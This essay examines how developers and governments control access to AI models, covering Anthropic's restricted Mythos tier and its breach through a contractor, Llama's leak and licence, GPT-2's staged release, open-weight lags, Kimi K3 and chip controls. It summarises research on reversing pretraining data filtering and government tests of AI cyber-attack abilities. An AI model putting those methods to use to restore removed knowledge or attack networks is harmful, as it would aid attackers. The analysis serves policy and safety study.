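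In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The public can use Fable, which has strengthened cyber safeguards, and the less capable Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Anthropic has since argued that vetted access is also the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

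Outsiders gained access to the restricted tier on its first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group got in through a contractor's environment. Later that month Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, wrote that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The vetting of organisations had not covered everyone who could reach the model through a supplier, and each new organisation brings its own staff and contractors.

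The record since then is better. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and no attempts to distil Mythos. Its best evidence is that Zhipu, another of the seven accused laboratories, tried to extract Fable's cyber skills but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees then moved to the older Opus 4.6 and to another US developer's leading model, because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker.

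Governments can also restrict access to Anthropic's tiers, and hosting the models gives Anthropic no authority to override them. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed strict restrictions on Mythos and Fable, out of concern that China and other blacklisted countries could use them. Anthropic disabled public access worldwide while it waited for clarification. By September it was again describing Fable as generally accessible.

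### The misuse that nobody reports

Almost all of these cases are public because Anthropic detected them and chose to publish them. They show that Anthropic catches some misuse, but not what share. A developer that bans 1,000 criminals could publish the same case studies whether 1,100 or 100,000 criminals had used its model.

More data on detected misuse does not show how much goes undetected. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. It had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the study omits anyone who escaped both. Data on detection delays has the same flaw because it covers only cases that Anthropic eventually found. In one of these, a group of criminals used a stolen access key for roughly three weeks.

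The choice of which cases to publish can also make misuse look worse than it is. Anthropic warns that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has seen. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

To estimate the share of rule-breaking it catches, a developer would need a count that does not start from its own detections. Outside testers could open accounts, break the rules in agreed ways and see how many of those accounts the developer finds. Investigators could also start from known crimes and trace which models the criminals used. The Mythos leak appears to be one case of discovery from outside. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests, but does not prove, that journalists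 knew about the group before the company's own monitoring found it.

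## Llama: use restrictions on published weights

Unlike Anthropic, Meta gave other people the weights of its Llama models. It tried to control how they used them, first by vetting applicants and later through a licence.

### The leak

In February 2023 Meta offered the first model, LLaMA, to researchers it approved case by case, CyberScoop reported. They received the weights and could adapt the model to any purpose. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a torrent link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the model without Meta's approval, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the file to others, so Meta had no central copy to take down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary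 AI model.

A leak like this needs only one recipient who shares the files. One version of LLaMA had 13 billion weights, which take up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes each. That fits easily on a USB drive like the one Dally would mention to senators in September.

In June, senators from the same subcommittee wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk and what it had done to prevent abuse. They named spam, fraud, malware and harassment among the dangers in the letter, which Senator Hawley's office (2023) published. A month later, Meta released its next model to a far wider public.

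### What the Llama 2 licence could do

Meta (2023) published Llama 2 on 18 July under a licence that allowed commercial use. Anyone who passed the model on had to include the licence agreement, and everyone had to follow Meta's usage policy. According to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, a service with more than 700 million monthly users also needs a separate licence from Meta, and nobody may use Llama 2's outputs to train a competing language model.

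Under Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model, or let others use it, for purposes including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", weapons development, and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. The policy also prohibits using it for fraud, disinformation, malware, spam, the unlicensed practice of law or medicine, and passing off its output as human. If everyone obeyed the policy, Llama 2 would not be used in weapons or power stations.

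If somebody uses a downloaded copy of Llama to write fraudulent letters in a bank's name, Meta never sees the requests, because they go to a machine that the fraudster controls. Meta could learn of the fraud from a tip, and its policy asks people to report violations. It could then terminate the agreement, but that would not delete the file. To stop the fraudster, Meta would have to identify them and take them to court. The licence gives California courts exclusive jurisdiction, which helps if the violator is a company in the state but is of little use against an anonymous fraudster abroad.

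Violators of these restrictions are hard to find. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) describes a lack of viable methods for tracing where a model or its output came from. It adds that even when developers can trace both, they have little infrastructure for detecting breaches.

The terms do influence people who want to follow them. After the LLaMA leak, Stanford researchers built a variant called Alpaca but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's rules while bad actors used the leaked model. Large companies probably behave more like the Stanford team, because they have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

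A website that distributes models can also enforce a licence. Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets, keeps a public record of takedown requests from governments and industry. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) counted ten entries by November 2023 and found that Hugging Face's staff had cited a clause in an underlying project's licence to justify a removal. Removing a model makes it harder to find, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

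### ChatBIT

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use built on a 13-billion-weight Llama model. Some of them worked under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had trained the model further to answer questions on military subjects and to gather and process intelligence, and they hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions. Their work became widely known on 1 November, when Reuters published Pomfret and Pang (2024), *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

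It is unclear which licence applied. Reuters identifies the base model as Llama 2 but dates it to February 2023, when only the original LLaMA existed. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B. If the model was the original LLaMA, the researchers could have used a leaked copy, and Meta's policy for Llama 2 may not have covered it. Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aviation company that the United States links to the PLA, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

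Accounts of ChatBIT's abilities differ. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, judged that it had apparently succeeded in demonstrations of intelligence analysis and mission support. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, pointed out that its developers had added only 100,000 military dialogues, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) used to train most such models. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say whether it had been put into service. The papers are good evidence that people tied to the PLA tried to use Llama for military purposes, though they only weakly suggest that these people gained much from it.

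Reuters learned of ChatBIT from a paper by the model's developers. If a military unit had kept such work secret, Meta would have had no evidence of it to find.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the alleged role of a "single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant, given how much China was already investing in AI. The spokesperson may well be right about ChatBIT. But if breaching the military ban makes no difference, the ban provided little protection. As far as the reporting shows, Meta did not sue anyone over ChatBIT.

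Within days, Meta was offering Llama to the US government for national security work. ArnoldIT's *Meta, AI, and the US Military* (2024), a blog post, quotes a press report that placed the offer after China's rumoured military use of Llama, but the timing does not prove that one caused the other. Meta kept the general ban, and the 2025 policy for Llama 4, as copied in the software licence archive ScanCode LicenseDB, still prohibits military uses. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, government agencies and others can write to the company about a prohibited use.

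Meta therefore decides whether each applicant gets an exception. An American agency that respects contracts has to wait for an answer, while the researchers behind ChatBIT could go ahead without one. In this case, the ban hindered the military that Meta wanted to help more than it hindered those researchers.

### Restrictions that disappear in reuse

Most people who build on an open-weight model do not want to break its rules, but they may never learn what the rules are. A model often goes through several developers before it reaches a finished product, and each has to pass on the terms.

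Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often this happens. They collected records of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, selected about 9,000 popular ones, and searched for them in software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. To exclude projects that only mentioned a model in a comment, they checked that the code ran it. This left about 136,000 entries for software projects. They then compared each model's licence with the licences in the project that used it.

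The researchers had usable licences on both sides for 362,424 links between a model and a project. By their rules, the project's licence conflicted with the model's in 35.5% of these, almost always because the project had adopted a permissive licence that lets people do nearly anything. Projects were least likely to keep licences written specially for AI models, which often restrict use, with only 0.4% retaining that type of licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found a similar pattern at an earlier stage of reuse, when developers adapt one model into another. Licences tended to drift from restrictive ones, such as those for Llama and Google's Gemma, towards permissive ones.

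The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two older sets of compatibility rules to the same stage, they found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2% of links. They argue that the older rules don't cover restrictions specific to AI. This is plausible, since the rules date from a time when software licences rarely mentioned military use or misinformation. But the 35.5% may include some harmless cases. A program that fetches Llama from Hugging Face when it runs does not necessarily distribute the model, and its author may have meant the permissive licence to cover only the code.

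The study also does not measure misuse. It counts a recipe app with the wrong licence file as a violation but omits a fraud operation that never publishes its code. A developer cannot cancel Meta's terms by leaving them out, so the terms may still bind the next user, who doesn't know about them. Carelessness probably explains much of the problem, since the researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence in 86.4% of the conflicts. Better tools could therefore help honest developers comply, but they would not stop people who intend to break the rules.

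### Leaving knowledge out of the model

Developers can also try to build limits into the weights, so that enforcement does not depend on a court. The Llama 4 policy forbids removing safety measures, but people who have the weights can still remove them. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on language models with 6.9 billion weights that they trained from scratch. They searched the training text for terms associated with biological threats. In the stricter version, they discarded every document with two or more such terms, which was more than 8% of the collection. In the other version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless.

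To avoid working with real weapons knowledge, the researchers tested the models on less sensitive questions about related biology. The filtered models did much worse on these than a model trained on the unfiltered data, and on one form of the test they did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models that had received safeguards only after their main training.

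Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that somebody with suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, but they expect the data to be the larger obstacle, because the questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce and material on real weapons should be harder to assemble. Neither group measured how hard assembling that material would be, so the strength of the safeguard against a well-funded attacker remains uncertain.

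A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a question or that a search tool retrieves. Filtering also does not appear to prevent harmful tendencies, such as producing abusive text or agreeing to a malicious request, perhaps because these do not depend on precise facts from a small number of documents. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or combined, withstood every attack.

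Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later improved the method by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could match the medical ability of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights, with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models that people worry about are far larger.

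In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them during training to push the model away from medical knowledge. For a model with about one billion weights, restoring performance on medical text took 20 times as much further training as after filtering alone. That was still only 2.09 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the original training. The suppression also somewhat damaged the model's knowledge of biology, a related subject the researchers wanted to keep.

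Results from specialised biology models are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues, several at the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that analyse proteins. The models got worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed about as good at others. However, restoring the lost ability with further training cost about $80 of computing, even for the largest model, and the researchers concluded the safeguard was "not durable".

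Filtering revives part of Dally's argument, since a developer that leaves knowledge out limits what every copy can do, at least until somebody puts it back. The developer doesn't need to see requests or identify users. But filtering can enforce only a small part of a policy like Llama 2's. Summarising intelligence reports and writing fraudulent letters both require a chatbot to read and write well, and a developer cannot remove those abilities without making the model useless to everybody else.

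### Reasons to publish weights

The loss of control has to be weighed against the benefits of letting outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, credits Llama with helping independent researchers work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model).

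Open weights also reduce dependence on suppliers. A clinic that runs a model on its own machines can draft letters to patients without sending their details to another company, and it can keep using the same version if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business. Meta cannot shut off a copy of Llama running on someone else's machine, whether the user is a clinic or a fraudster.

In an essay that Fortune (2026) reported on in August, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and he presented American open models as an answer to Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Meta has a commercial interest in this view because it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, but concentrated control over an important technology is a reasonable concern.

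Another argument is that the risk of a release depends on what it adds to what people can already get. If a fraudster can already download a similar model, another one gives them little, and keeping it private hurts honest users more than the fraudster. Meta's remark about an outdated version of Llama relies on this reasoning. The argument is convincing for a model that is no better than existing ones, but less so for the first open model with a new dangerous ability. Each release also raises the baseline for judging the next. Developers cannot correct a misjudgment afterwards because nobody can roll back all the existing copies, as the International AI Safety Report says in a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote. The Foundation for American Innovation values what Llama has done for research, but expects the drawbacks of open weights to outweigh the benefits at some point as models become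 more capable.

Developers now decide model by model. Rathi and Radford report that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering of their training data, though O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what it removed. The developers of two open biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out data on many viruses. Meta offers its Muse Spark models through a hosted service, and in August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family small enough to run on a laptop. It also said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model.

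## GPT-2 and its successors: how long a capability stays with one developer

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, somebody else may train a model that does the same things. The time this takes limits what the developer can achieve by withholding the model. OpenAI ran an early test of withholding in 2019 with GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by today's standards, and could continue an opening sentence for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) that it would withhold this version, along with the training data and code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages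 and abusive posts. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper instead.

OpenAI did not expect to keep GPT-2's capability to itself. It wrote that some researchers could already reproduce its results, and that withholding the full model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a later survey, describes the decision as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

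The company then published increasingly large versions of GPT-2, a method called staged release. It released versions with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full model followed on 5 November, according to Synced (2019). One reason OpenAI gave for the May release was that many others could already train a model about as good, so its timetable depended partly on its competitors' progress.

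### Two students and $50,000 of computing

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it knew of no public release of a model as large as its own. Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large version, and so had a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. An undergraduate in Munich had trained a copy on computing donated through a Google research programme. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he or she promised to publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to, but July evidently passed without a release. So the full-size model stayed out of public hands for several months because several groups each chose not to release it, though any one of them could have.

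Two master's students at Brown University ended OpenAI's sole possession of GPT-2's capabilities in August 2019 by replicating the model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no earlier experience with language models. They adapted the published code of a similar model, Grover, and rebuilt the training data as OpenAI had, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. On most test collections, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2. They valued the cloud computing, which Google provided, at about $50,000 and noted that slower methods would have cost much less. They published the weights, arguing that such models were also the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

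OpenAI's decision therefore kept a model of this quality from the public for about six months. OpenAI still completed the staged release in November. It acknowledged that larger models had appeared since August, but wanted to give other developers an example of the full process.

A staged release can also fail much sooner if the weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

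### What OpenAI learned about misuse

In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It also admitted it could not be aware of every threat.

There are at least three explanations for the apparent lack of misuse of GPT-2. The model may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, the delay in its release may have discouraged people from trying, or people may have misused it without OpenAI noticing. The first seems most likely to me, because OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as models became more coherent.

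Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, an OpenAI partner, showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They trained it further on the writings of four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and the resulting models could produce propaganda for each.

Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the version already public scored 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

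The nine-month delay allowed time to study how to detect machine-written text, but it did not produce a reliable detector. In August, OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. The one it released in November caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI judged too low for the detector to be used alone.

### How far open-weight models trail

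Today's counterpart to the Brown replication is an open-weight model that matches the best closed model of a few months earlier. Several organisations estimate this lag, and their results depend on what they test and how they define catching up.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests). For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model released by then and identified the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

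"Not clearly better" is a generous standard, because an open model can meet it while scoring slightly lower than the older leader. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which is higher than GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months.

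*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tests only cyber skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and also used longer simulated attacks. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed most similarly and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on "The Last Ones".

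The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. Two of the nine benchmarks used held-out questions, which developers could not have trained on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a cyber estimate from October 2026.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
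| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is a matter of months in all of these estimates, but they do not establish a trend. Epoch's general estimate rose slightly while AISI's cyber estimate fell, and Epoch's later cyber estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will soon reproduce the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

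The true lag between closed and open-weight models is probably longer than Epoch AI's headline figure. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, and Epoch can include only models with enough public results.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would release the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve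 months behind.

A week later, government testers published less dramatic results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn known flaws into working attacks, using 41 recent flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The most capable models became able to run any code on the target in about half the cases on average, while K3 never did. In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

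Both reports can be right, because a model can write web pages as well as the best closed model and still be much worse at breaking into computers. A tie on one benchmark does not show that two models are equally useful. The "lead" in the Axios headline covers some skills in which the gap had closed and others in which it was still wide.

K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody gave it access. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. For an ordinary criminal, the practical gap between K3 and a leading closed model may therefore be smaller than the test results suggest.

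The US government responded mainly by threatening the companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions and trade restrictions on Chinese firms that distil American models on an industrial scale, Axios reported, and the Commerce Department was investigating possible breaches of its chip export rules. Singh reports in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's latest chips and used additional computing power in Thailand.

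Sanctions could make the next Kimi slower and more expensive to build. They might also deter American companies from using the current one, which would matter because Chinese models have made up at least 30% of business use every week since February on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. But sanctions, like Meta's licence, cannot delete downloaded copies. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor's view that governments can't stop software at the border and should strengthen their defences instead. Another drawback, according to Axios, is that restrictions might protect American developers at home while leaving users abroad to their Chinese rivals.

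### Why catching up gets cheaper

Developing a capability for the first time is expensive, but reproducing it usually costs less. Chips improve, researchers find training methods that need less computing, and later developers know from the start that the goal is achievable. They can also train their models on the answers of the leader's model.

If the first developer spends C dollars and the cost of reaching the same capability falls by a factor of g each year, the cost after t years is C/g^t. If C is $100 million and g is 3, the cost after four years is about $1.2 million. If g is 6, it is about $77,000. A $50,000 budget like the Brown students' would be enough after a little over four years if g is 6, and after almost seven if g is 3.

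Doubling g thus makes a sixteenfold difference over four years, and nobody knows g precisely. Its value depends on the capability, the test, and whether one counts cheaper chips as well as better methods. It may also change from year to year. Prices for running models show how much the choice of example matters. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The older model cost 2.5 times as much as the newer one in the first comparison and about 45 times as much in the second. Extrapolating from one pair would therefore give a very different forecast from extrapolating from the other, and neither ratio is an estimate of g, because customers' prices include profit margins and leave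 out most of the work of training.

Falling costs also help the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more people afford a given capability, and the performance effect lets a developer achieve more with the same computing power. In the example with g = 3, a leader that still spends $100 million after four years gets what would have cost $8.1 billion at the start. The developers with the most computing power therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later.

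By the same arithmetic, if capability depended only on spending and efficiency, a rival with a third of the leader's budget would be roughly one year behind at g = 3 and seven months behind at g = 6. A student with $50,000 would be several years behind. In practice, distillation and published research can shorten these delays, and secrecy can lengthen them.

This is a good argument that the leader will have a dangerous capability first, but a weaker one that the leader will notice it first. People found uses for ChatGPT that OpenAI had not planned, and outsiders working with an older open model may discover a harmful use that its developer never tested for. The warning also helps others only if the leader looks for dangers and tells people what it finds.

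### The cost of running a copy

A model that is free to download can still need expensive machines to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Singh. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, more than 200 times as much as the LLaMA model that would have fitted on Dally's USB drive. Developers can store weights more compactly, but K3 would still be far too large for a home computer.

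This slows the spread of private copies more than it slows use. People can rent the machines or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI estimated that a long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A company that runs an open model for others can choose to monitor its customers and turn some away, much as Anthropic does. But a government or a well-funded criminal group can avoid such a company by buying or renting its own machines.

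Smaller models later offer the same abilities on cheaper hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year.

### What a few months are worth

A developer that withholds a model keeps the capability to itself only until another developer publishes something similar. If the closest rival is six months behind and releases its weights, a leader that withholds its model for two years gets about six months of exclusivity. It gets longer only if its rivals also hold back, as several did with GPT-2.

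Six months is enough time for some useful work. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Developers can test for dangerous abilities, and outside researchers can study misuse, as OpenAI's partners did. Six months may be too short for slower work, since *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that substantial research on how a system affects society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

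The time before other developers match a capability helps defenders only if their fixes reach users. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 studied public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and worked out from them how to attack the unpatched versions. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 apiece, each needing only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers had already found and fixed those flaws, so more warning about AI would have helped their users less than a faster update.

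## Nvidia: whether a chip maker can control what its chips do

A developer that wants to match a withheld model needs chips to train its own, and anyone who downloads a model as large as Kimi K3 needs chips to run it. Governments cannot recall a downloaded model, but they can try to control the chips. Most of that effort concerns Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips.

Controlling who gets a chip is a separate problem from controlling what it computes. A car dealer can check a buyer's driving licence without learning where the buyer will drive. Nvidia's main product, the graphics processing unit (GPU), performs the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. This arithmetic is used to draw scenes in video games and to multiply the large tables of numbers inside an AI model. A GPU that runs a chatbot does the same kind of multiplication whether the chatbot is writing a clinic's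 letter to a patient or a fraudster's letter that claims to come from a bank.

### Making gaming cards worse at mining

Nvidia once tried to control what its chips compute. Early in 2021, people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum were competing with gamers for Nvidia's graphics cards. Miners repeatedly guessed the answer to a numerical puzzle, and their income depended on the hash rate, the number of guesses a card could make per second.

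Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced Nvidia's response a week before the company launched its RTX 3060 gaming card. The card's driver, the software through which a computer operates it, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate, or mining speed, by about half. Miners could buy a separate line of processors, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Limits RTX 3060 Hash Rate, Unveils New 'Cryptocurrency Mining Processor' Line* described as an incentive to accompany the limiter. Wuebbling conceded that Nvidia's GPUs are programmable and that "users are constantly discovering new applications for them".

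The limiter worked by making mining less profitable. For example, a $330 card that earned a miner $6 a day at full speed would pay for itself in 55 days, but at half speed it would take 110. The miner could still use the card but had less reason to outbid a gamer for it.

Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise because every miner had to run the same published algorithm, which read from a large table in memory in a distinctive pattern. The driver could check for that pattern without knowing anything about the miner.

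In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally published a test version of the driver without the limiter, and people kept copies after the company withdrew it. Nvidia extended the limiter to more cards that spring, but by May 2022 popular mining software could get full speed from most of the limited cards. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a way of confirming transactions that needs no mining, which removed the reason for the limiter.

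Nvidia therefore slowed this one use for about fifteen months, though less effectively towards the end. It designed both the card and the driver, and it was looking for a single known algorithm. A company that wanted to stop its chips from being used to write fraudulent letters would have a much harder task, because no pattern in the arithmetic distinguishes those letters from honest ones.

Nvidia has also tried to limit use through a licence. In late 2017 it changed the terms for its GeForce driver, the software that runs its gaming cards, to prohibit deploying it in data centres. The new terms made an exception for blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia had a commercial reason for the restriction, since it charges several times as much for data-centre cards as for gaming cards.

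Like Meta's licence for Llama, the clause mainly influences organisations that read contracts and fear lawsuits. It also restricts where the cards are used rather than what they are used for, so a hospital that used gaming cards in its data centre to find tumours in scans would breach it, but a criminal who used the same card at home to write malware would not.

### Export controls since 2022

Governments have concentrated on who gets the chips. The United States announced its first broad controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recounts in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, decided which chips needed a licence for China by how fast they could compute and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800,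 which computed as fast as its controlled A100 but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and judged chips mainly by computing performance.

Controls have since expanded "in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

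The United States also relaxed its controls on one powerful chip, Nvidia's H200. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 BIS replaced a presumption that it would deny licences with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
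- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers for domestic use.
- Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- A third party in the United States must test the chips' performance and security.
- Chips that enter the United States on their way to China incur a 25% tariff.

These conditions control how many chips are sold and who can buy them. Screening may exclude a military laboratory, but an approved internet company could use its H200s either to recommend videos or to train a model that the military later adopts.

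Nvidia needed consent from both the US and Chinese governments to make these sales. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors. Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

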